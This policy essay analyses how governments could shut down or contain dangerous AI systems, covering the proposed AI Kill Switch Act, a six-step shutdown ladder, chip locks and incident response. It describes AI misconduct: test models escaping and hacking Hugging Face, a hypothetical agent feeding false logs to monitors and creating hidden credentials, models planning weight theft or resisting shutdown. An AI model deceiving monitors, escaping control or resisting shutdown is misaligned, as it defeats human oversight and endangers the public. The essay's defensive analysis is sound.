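In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and all modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to state in writing when it would carry one out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

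SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down mostly to the developer. Its shutdown duty would have covered only models the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies on other people's machines.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition is sensible because a system that controls railway signals, for example, should leave them at red when it stops. But the high-risk category depends mostly on what a system is for, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure, so a general-purpose model that does AI research inside a company would probably fall outside it. Another article lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose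 model, but a recall does little about a model the company never put on the market.

American officials have had to rely on laws written for other purposes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the June letter and finds that none of the most obvious laws squarely supports it. Export law covers the "release" of technology, but someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

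### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create both the authority to order a shutdown and the capability to carry it out. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23.

The bill covers a company that operates an AI system developed with computing worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud services. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a new company that launched a model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would not be covered until January 2028. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule each year.

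A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling a capability or moving users to an earlier version.

To issue an emergency order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

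- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

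The secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, and a credible risk of one is not enough. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, an agent that hid one action from its monitor would qualify. The secretary can therefore act early, but also has a great deal of discretion, since such minor incidents may be common at any large developer. The main limit is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the incident.

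The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. It could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, so the system would stay off indefinitely if the secretary did nothing. The company would have to preserve the weights and records. Officials would verify the shutdown by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

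Defying an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the higher fine would be only about 15% of revenue. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would be more effective against a determined company but would take time.

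Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, which would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

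The bill's largest gap is that it excludes structured tests and systems that a company does not offer to others. An intelligence explosion would begin with such internal systems. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that this incident began in a structured test of a model OpenAI had not released, and that the bill excludes both such tests and such models.

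### Who decides, what goes off, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who should decide on a shutdown, what it should switch off and when it is justified.

The Kill Switch Act lets a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president and can act within hours, decide whether to order a shutdown. A judge would be more independent but slower, and software would be faster than either. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

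Automatic shutdown is attractive when a system acts much faster than people, but false alarms limit how much it should be allowed to shut down. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly raises the alarm in one run out of 100,000. If each alarm stops one agent, ten customers a day have to restart a job. If each alarm stops the whole model, the service fails ten times a day. It would be reasonable to let software stop a single agent, an engineer stop a model, and only a senior official stop everything a company runs.

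How much a shutdown order turns off depends partly on which models and users the company can separate. In June, Anthropic could keep its other models on but could not cut off only foreign users. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would have had a different perverse effect, shutting out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem.

The most bitter dispute in June was over when to order a shutdown. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak of Fable could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least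 answerable instrument" the administration had.

The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring a specific finding, a report to Congress and court review, but it doesn't require the secretary to show the company the evidence. Congress could require this without slowing an emergency order, for instance by giving officials a day after the shutdown to hand the evidence over.

### Six steps to pulling the plug

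Even when a shutdown order is clear, someone must be physically able to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, examines how American officials could stop a system that had escaped its operators' control. It ranks the possible responses, starting with the most precise and least disruptive.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
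|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has passwords, tokens or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
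| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many private companies, and their legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses compute abroad |

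The first three steps depend on companies acting against their commercial interests. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies are hard to persuade to turn off their sources of revenue. It says that developers who saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident. Some of those reasons may have been good, since a model in an artificial test may behave differently elsewhere. But the company judging the evidence would also lose revenue if it shut the model down.

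At the fourth step, a data centre operator that cuts off a customer because of a phone call may be sued for breach of contract. A court order would protect the operator, and courts can sometimes act quickly. In 2011 a federal court let the Justice Department take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send those computers a command to stop running the malware. But the prosecutors could prepare their case in advance, and the software was not trying to outwit them.

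For the fifth step, officials could turn to a 1934 communications law that lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of one. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a runaway commercial program counts as a threat of war. Even with clear authority, officials would have to find every connection, because missing even one might make the shutdown fail.

Colgan and colleagues identify four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people may not agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people responsible, so officials should not multiply the separate probabilities to estimate the chance of all four happening together, because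 that could underestimate the risk.

In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the law and send soldiers to the data centre. Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly fall away in such an emergency, but they are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system on machines that officials can identify. Officials are most likely to hesitate over a system like this, because the harm is serious but nobody is sure it justifies breaking the law.

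### An agent in a rented data centre

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model for private use. The firm retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space and power for their computers.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It begins extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

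Step 1 fails because the agent is supplying false logs to the firm's own monitoring, which therefore shows nothing. Step 2 fails because the agent has been creating new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. Step 3 fails because the licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the original developer no operational control over the retrained agent or its hardware.

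The firm could still switch off its rented machines if someone convinced it that its logs were false, which would be by far the easiest solution. If the firm did not believe the warning, officials would have to approach the data centre's operator, who would see a customer with a valid contract and paid bills. The officials would probably need a court order, which would require evidence linking the break-ins to those particular machines. Cutting the whole building's network or power instead would also disconnect tenants who had done nothing wrong.

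The Kill Switch Act would help little here. A mid-sized firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent, so the act would probably not cover the firm. It might well cover the original developer, but the developer has no way to shut down this copy. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

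A regulator could close much of this gap by setting conditions on the contract. It could forbid developers to license powerful models for private use unless the developer kept a way to disable each copy or the data centre's operator agreed in advance to obey a shutdown order. Customers would object that a developer could then disable their copies during a commercial dispute, so the contract would also have to limit when the developer could do so.

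### Finding the machines and cutting the power

Officials have to know where a system is running before they can cut its power. Training is much easier to locate than use. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the places that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible. A large model in use may also be spread over many computers, so that cutting power at one point would not stop it. A government could require companies to keep a current record of where each powerful model runs, and to store it with an outside party so that the model could not alter the record. The record would not cover secret copies, but it would otherwise help officials find a model faster.

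The next difficulty is that data centres are designed to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department has let grid operators tell large power users to switch to their own generators during heat waves. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the capacity of the country's backup generators at 35 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. So the federal government already has an emergency power over data centres' electricity supply, but its purpose is to free up electricity for other users while the computers keep running.

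Some data centres will barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Several of these projects have run into trouble, and some may never open. For any that do open, a shutdown order would have to cover the generators and fuel supply as well as the grid connection.

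The law, like the physical infrastructure, is poorly prepared for an emergency shutdown. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then a rogue agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues add the same caveat to their own analysis, noting that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

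Using contracts would be simpler than passing new electricity law. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities approve a data centre's power supply only if they keep a binding right to reduce or cut that supply in an emergency. The proposal is meant for heat waves, but a similar clause could cover a verified AI emergency and require the operator to switch off its generators too. The clause should also specify how the utility checks that an order is genuine, since a forged order could be used to attack a competitor or a hospital.

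### Locks in the chips

A lock in the chip itself, such as the expiring licence that Aguirre describes, would avoid the problem of backup power. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a proposal from researchers in which a small processor on the chip would check a digital certificate and disable or slow the chip if the certificate was false or out of date. The researchers also suggest that certain training runs should need approval from several outside regulators, much as a nuclear weapon needs a code before it will work.

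This would change the fourth and sixth steps of the ladder. The chips would stop when nobody renewed their certificates, so officials would not have to persuade a data centre's operator or find its generators. Officials might not need to know where the chips were. Chips that had left the country would stop too, unless someone had bypassed the lock.

How quickly the chips stopped would depend on how long each certificate lasted. With monthly renewal, a dangerous system might run for another 30 days after officials decided to stop it. With hourly renewal, it would stop within the hour, but a two-hour failure at the licensing office would switch off every chip that depended on it. A reasonable compromise would be short certificates for chips used in training and automated research, where an accidental stop costs money, and longer ones for chips that serve hospitals.

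The technology is only partly ready. Some AI chips can already prove to a remote computer that they are running approved software, a feature that cloud companies sell to customers who want privacy. Using it as a government shutdown system would require a trusted licensing office, hardware that resists tampering by its owner, and manufacturers willing to build it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed kill switches in 2025, arguing that they would help hackers. The objection is serious because a flaw in the shutdown mechanism could affect millions of chips at once and be difficult to repair. Dividing the keys used to sign licenses among several institutions would reduce the risk of theft but not of a design flaw.

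The other problem is that existing chips have no locks. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, one-eighth of the stock would still be unlocked after three years. If training efficiency also kept doubling every four and a half months, that eighth could train a model that would have needed 256 times as many chips three years earlier. Locks would therefore have to be in place well before an intelligence explosion, and officials would still have to keep track of the older chips.

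### When society depends on the system

Even if a shutdown would work, a government might not dare to order one after an intelligence explosion, because a superintelligent system might by then run hospitals, balance the electricity grid and defend military networks. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says AI systems are rapidly being embedded in American government, defence and infrastructure, and it treats the continuity of compute as a national security priority. That concern is reasonable, but the extra power supplies and spare data centres that keep a system running through an attack would also do so through an attempted shutdown.

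A faulty software update in 2024 gives some idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. The update, from the security company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Society recovered because people could restart the machines and return to software they knew. Shutting down an AI system that had replaced the people who once did its work would be far more disruptive.

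Dependence on an AI system weakens the threat of shutting it down. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a misbehaving system will kill 100,000 people if they leave it on, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If switching it off would kill 5,000 hospital patients, it is better to leave it running. Hospital backups that reduced those deaths to 200 would make it better to switch the system off, even with the same evidence against it.

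One of the most valuable clauses in the Kill Switch Act would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider measures that move essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a good substitute if it is safer and staff still know how to use it, but a poor one if it has the same hidden fault or trained the system that failed. Essential services would do better with a backup from a different developer and enough staff who can work without either system.

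Hospitals would also have to practise working without their main AI system. Those in the United States already test their emergency generators regularly, and a regulator could similarly require an hour each month without the AI. The drills would be inconvenient and occasionally harmful, but they would reveal dependence while it was still possible to reduce it, and they would make a real shutdown less frightening to order. The fear in the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) would be justified in a country that had never rehearsed a shutdown.

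Rivals add to the pressure to leave AI systems on. CEPA argues that the June shutdown angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground, though it lasted only 18 days and involved two commercial models. If a government switched off the system defending its military networks, its generals would have to trust that no enemy would take advantage. An enemy might even fake an incident to provoke the shutdown. Defence systems therefore need separate backups, and a government would be more willing to shut down its own systems if its rivals had agreed to do the same.

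If copies of an AI system exist abroad, no single country can be sure of shutting it down. An American order binds an American company, and the Kill Switch Act would let officials investigate outside the country only as far as other laws allow. If a foreign company had a copy of the weights, the American government could ask the company's host country for help or stop supplying the company with chips. Unless one of these worked, a shutdown in the United States would end the system's benefits there while the danger continued abroad.

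### Where a shutdown remains useful

Shutdown is most useful against training runs and automated AI research inside a developer. The large training sites are relatively few and easy to find, and stopping an experiment does not disrupt essential services such as hospitals. A pause also interrupts the process that makes later systems harder to control. Unfortunately, the leading American bill concentrates on commercial services, which are more disruptive to switch off and less important to an intelligence explosion.

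A shutdown order works well against a model that the developer offers as an online service, provided the company cooperates and users have an alternative. Privately licensed copies are harder to stop, but a government can stop many of them if it has required a record of their locations and a way to disable each one. If the weights have been published or stolen, the government can shut down only the copies it finds. That may still be worth doing when the dangerous use needs a large data centre, since few people have one.

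For a system that runs essential services, slowing it, removing one capability or returning to an earlier version will often be better than a full stop. The remaining case is a superintelligence that actively resists shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?* considers how capabilities might grow very fast and calls quicker shutdown of servers or data centres perhaps "a minor palliative". That seems right for a system that already has copies in several countries and people willing to protect it. If the system is still confined to one developer's machines, a fast shutdown might be the only way to prevent it from gaining those copies and protectors. Officials will probably have to order that shutdown before they are certain the system is dangerous.

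## Responding when a system is already out of control

Shutdown is one part of an emergency response. First, somebody has to detect that a system is out of control, escalate the problem to people with the power to act, and decide what to do. Responders can then contain the system by shutting it down, cancelling its passwords, or warning its likely victims. Recovery comes last and involves repairing the damage and deciding whether the system may run again.

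### What RAND found missing

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how well the American government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

Governments and developers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or which warning signs matter most, and this makes detection harder. They rely mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and outsiders check little of either. Anyone can modify an open model with hardly any oversight.

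Companies' safety policies differ on when to raise the alarm, and there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. An engineer who sees something worrying may therefore not know whether it is serious enough to alert a minister.

Somani and colleagues argue that firewalls and malware detection are essential to containing a system but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

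One proposal is for governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track compute, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. This leaves most of the practical work of containment to developers, which makes sense while the system is on their machines. Once the system has left, the developer may have no more access to it than anyone else, so governments need their own plan.

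### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: preparing for and trying to prevent it, watching for early signs, limiting the harm, and rebuilding. A national standards committee has applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

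The severity levels look like the thresholds that RAND found missing. But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The researchers want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards for each level of capability. Developers can drop such commitments when they are voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

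Zhang and colleagues compare their interest in prevention to an interest in fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. RAND's study is more about how to respond once prevention has failed. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to take more care with a model, but it doesn't help officials decide what to do about a model that has already escaped. In that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending public and internal access to the model while cloud companies look for rogue copies and cut off their computing power.

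China's system for responding to AI problems had a small test in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread fast through Chinese companies and local governments. Officials warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete important data, and regulators quickly moved to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. A hidden failure would be a harder test than a product everybody could see, because local officials and companies have reason to conceal bad news from Beijing, as officials did with the first SARS cases in 2002 and 2003.

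### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Members of Congress proposed new laws, and a White House official told Reuters that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

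Hugging Face and OpenAI handled almost the whole emergency. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and chose the outside experts who would help it investigate. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. Two members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI why it had not identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). The following week, Trump was asked about controls and said he didn't want to restrict the developers (The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking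 at AI Controls*).

This worked fairly well because the victim was a skilled technology company with its own AI tools. A hospital or a small water company might not have noticed anything. Officials who wanted to help would also have struggled to keep up. The Daily Signal cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions by the models between July 9 and July 13. Spread evenly over five days, that is about one every 25 seconds, or nearly 150 in the hour it might take officials to arrange a meeting.

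### Who would command an American response

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

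The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, on subjects including "model control and accountability." Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and other problems. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

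By early December the Force had warned companies but had not published a plan for an AI emergency. In mid-November it reportedly advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The details are uncertain because the source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's blog post with inconsistent dates.

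The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) points out that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and that the agencies also want to hear about near misses.

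This partly provides the shared definition that RAND wanted, but not the missing threshold. A test model that sends an unwanted visa application could qualify as a control incident, though it would be too minor for a cabinet meeting. The practices are also for developers, so they don't specify who in government would take charge. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

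Clayton is the obvious person to take charge, but his office mainly coordinates intelligence agencies and does not normally give orders to private companies. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents assigned the FBI to pursue the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security to help the victims, and the intelligence director's office to supply intelligence. This division is poorly suited to an AI agent that acts without instructions, because there may be no attacker to pursue. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is not among the Force's four leaders, the power to order a shutdown.

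In November, Clayton also agreed to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). With one person in all three jobs, fewer officials have to agree before the government acts. But an emergency involving AI, computer networks and a foreign power would require him to do all three jobs at once, and he would need a deputy authorized to make decisions while he was asleep or on a plane.

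Wasinger and Yang (2026) argue in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the Force should prepare for ordinary safeguards to fail, because the dispute between safety and innovation is unlikely to end. An emergency plan has a political advantage because people can support it without agreeing on how likely the emergency is.

### A report on a Friday evening

Suppose an engineer at an American developer phones the country's AI safety institute at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Monitoring software has flagged that an internal research agent may have copied an unreleased model's weights to a computer outside the company. The logs for the relevant 40 minutes are missing. Most of the engineer's colleagues think a backup job went wrong.

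At 6 p.m., the institute has to check that the call is genuine, because AI systems can raise false alarms. In July, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer notes that the company did not detect it until late September. The duty officer calls back on a number agreed in advance and asks the developer to copy its remaining logs to storage that no AI agent can alter. Neither step needs a new law, but the institute must have someone on duty who knows the system and has the necessary security clearance.

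At 7 p.m., the developer's managers want to wait until morning. The institute can only advise them, so it needs to reach an official who can give them orders. If nobody has decided in advance who that official is, finding out may take the next few hours.

**8 p.m.** Officials on a secure call disagree about whether the escape is real, and neither side can prove the other wrong tonight. The institute's chief scientist puts the chance of a real escape at 30%. A cyber official puts it at 2%, because the developer's previous alarms all turned out to be software faults.

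They can still decide a good deal, because the measures open to them differ so much in cost. A measure is worth taking if the chance of a real escape, multiplied by the loss the measure would then prevent, is greater than its cost. With some invented figures:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if the escape is real | Worth taking if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the developer's internal research agents for a day | $20 million | $5 billion | 0.4% |
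| Also switch off its public service for a day | $500 million | A further $2 billion | 25% |

Both officials should favour the pause, even the one who thinks the alarm is almost certainly false. They should seek more evidence to make the decision about the public service, because it is the only decision that depends on which of them is right.

At 9 p.m., they agree to pause the agents. No American law clearly lets them order this, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a purely internal system. They can only ask the company, which may reasonably want to know who will pay the $20 million. A statute could let a named official order such a pause on modest evidence, if the order lapsed after 24 hours unless someone more senior renewed it.

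At 10 p.m., cloud companies start searching their machines for the copied weights. They too need legal protection. American law lets them voluntarily give customers' data to the government in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, but their lawyers may doubt that copied weights qualify. If the search leads abroad, officials will also need a foreign counterpart they can reach immediately.

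By 2 a.m., the search has found nothing. Suppose it had a 60% chance of finding a copy by now if one existed, and no chance of mistaking something else for one. The chief scientist's estimate should then fall from 30% to about 15%, and the cyber official's from 2% to 0.8%. Both estimates are still above the threshold for the pause but are now below the threshold for switching off the public service, so the officials agree on what to do even though they still disagree about what happened.

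At noon on Saturday, engineers recover the missing logs and trace the false alarm to a faulty backup job. Somebody now needs the authority to end the pause, which planners easily forget to provide for. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no plan for cancelling a false alert and consulted federal officials first.

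### False alarms and late action

If the escape had been real, delay would have reduced the chance of containing the system. If the copied system had a 5% chance each hour of establishing itself somewhere officials could not reach, they would still have had an 86% chance of containing it by acting at 9 p.m., three hours after the call. By 6 a.m. on Monday, the chance would have been under 5%.

Whether a government should pause at every alarm depends on how often alarms turn out to be real. If each pause costs $20 million and pausing at a real alarm prevents a loss of $5 billion, a government that receives 50 alarms a year, one of them real, spends $1 billion to save $5 billion. If it receives 500 and one is real, it spends $10 billion, twice what it saves. Nobody has good figures on how often alarms are real yet, but reports of near misses would help. Hoefer expects a body of such reports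 to show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm.

The calculation stops being useful if the possible loss includes human extinction, because the threshold for pausing falls to almost zero and any alarm would justify a pause. No government would keep this up. After a dozen disruptive pauses for false alarms, officials would start to ignore the alarms or forbid the institute to raise them. A system trying to escape, or a foreign government, could exploit this by setting off false alarms until officials stopped responding. It would be more practical to make each pause less disruptive, for instance by stopping only the agents that could have been involved.

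False alarms can also discourage companies from reporting problems. The engineer in the example made an honest report, and the company lost a day of research. Next time, the managers may want to investigate quietly over the weekend before telling anyone. Hoefer describes a similar difficulty with written reports. A candid account of what failed and what engineers knew can help prevent the next incident, but it can also help someone sue the company. Relief from liability would reduce the fear of lawsuits, though broad relief could also excuse carelessness. A narrower arrangement would compensate a company for a pause that followed a prompt report and penalise it heavily if it hid the same facts.

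Officials have an incentive to wait before pausing a system. An official who orders a needless pause soon has to justify the cost and face an angry company, whereas nobody complains if the official waits and nothing happens. Because most alarms are false, waiting will usually look prudent, but it can be disastrous when an alarm is real. Written thresholds for ordering a pause would help, because an official who followed them could defend the decision even if the alarm proved false.

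An intelligence explosion would leave much less time to respond. The officials in the example took three hours to verify a phone call, find one another and agree on the least disruptive measure available. If the escaped system worked ten times as fast, the chance of containing it after three hours would be 21% instead of 86%. At that speed, the developer's monitoring software would have to start the pause automatically, and officials would use the three hours to decide whether to lift it.

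## Running or owning the most advanced AI project

In the Friday-evening example, officials could only ask the developer to pause its research agents, whereas a government that ran the project could order the pause. Unlike inspectors and licensors, it could also choose the managers, set the research goals and decide how fast to go. However, ownership would not make the AI system more obedient, and it would remove a company that might refuse a bad order.

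### From contracts to nationalisation

A government can take control of a developer by degrees:

| Arrangement | What it lets the government do | What the government still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with security rules | Specify work, vet staff and guard the model weights | Direct research outside the contract |
| Board seat or veto | Hear of plans early and block some of them | Make the company do something it opposes |
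| Supervised merger | Set one pace for former competitors | Run the project without the companies' help |
| Nationalisation | Own the weights, and appoint or dismiss the managers | Count on an independent company to object |

The Defense Production Act lets the American president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and direct the supply of scarce facilities (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A president might use these powers to reserve so much compute for one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The wording of the act seems to allow this, but it is doubtful whether a president could do it without support from Congress or the courts.

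Politicians and companies have recently shown more interest in government shareholdings. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). With ordinary shares, a 5% owner would receive 5% of the dividends, but the other shareholders could outvote it. A special share with a veto would give the government far more control, even if the share had little financial value. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company.

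Bostrom proposes a related model, in which companies with shareholders from many countries develop advanced AI under government rules or in partnership with a government. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* describes it as a temporary compromise, not a way to govern superintelligence itself. In such a partnership, a dangerous step could require the consent of both the company and the government, whereas under nationalisation the government's consent would be enough.

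*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that full nationalisation is very unlikely in the United States because of its cost, the legal challenges and the state's lack of capacity. The paper favours a partnership that lets companies profit, since the government would need their willing help. But a financial crisis could make nationalisation more politically acceptable. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved unviable in the market, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). A government that rescued a bankrupt developer would suddenly become responsible for its most dangerous systems, perhaps without a plan for running them.

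### The case for a single project

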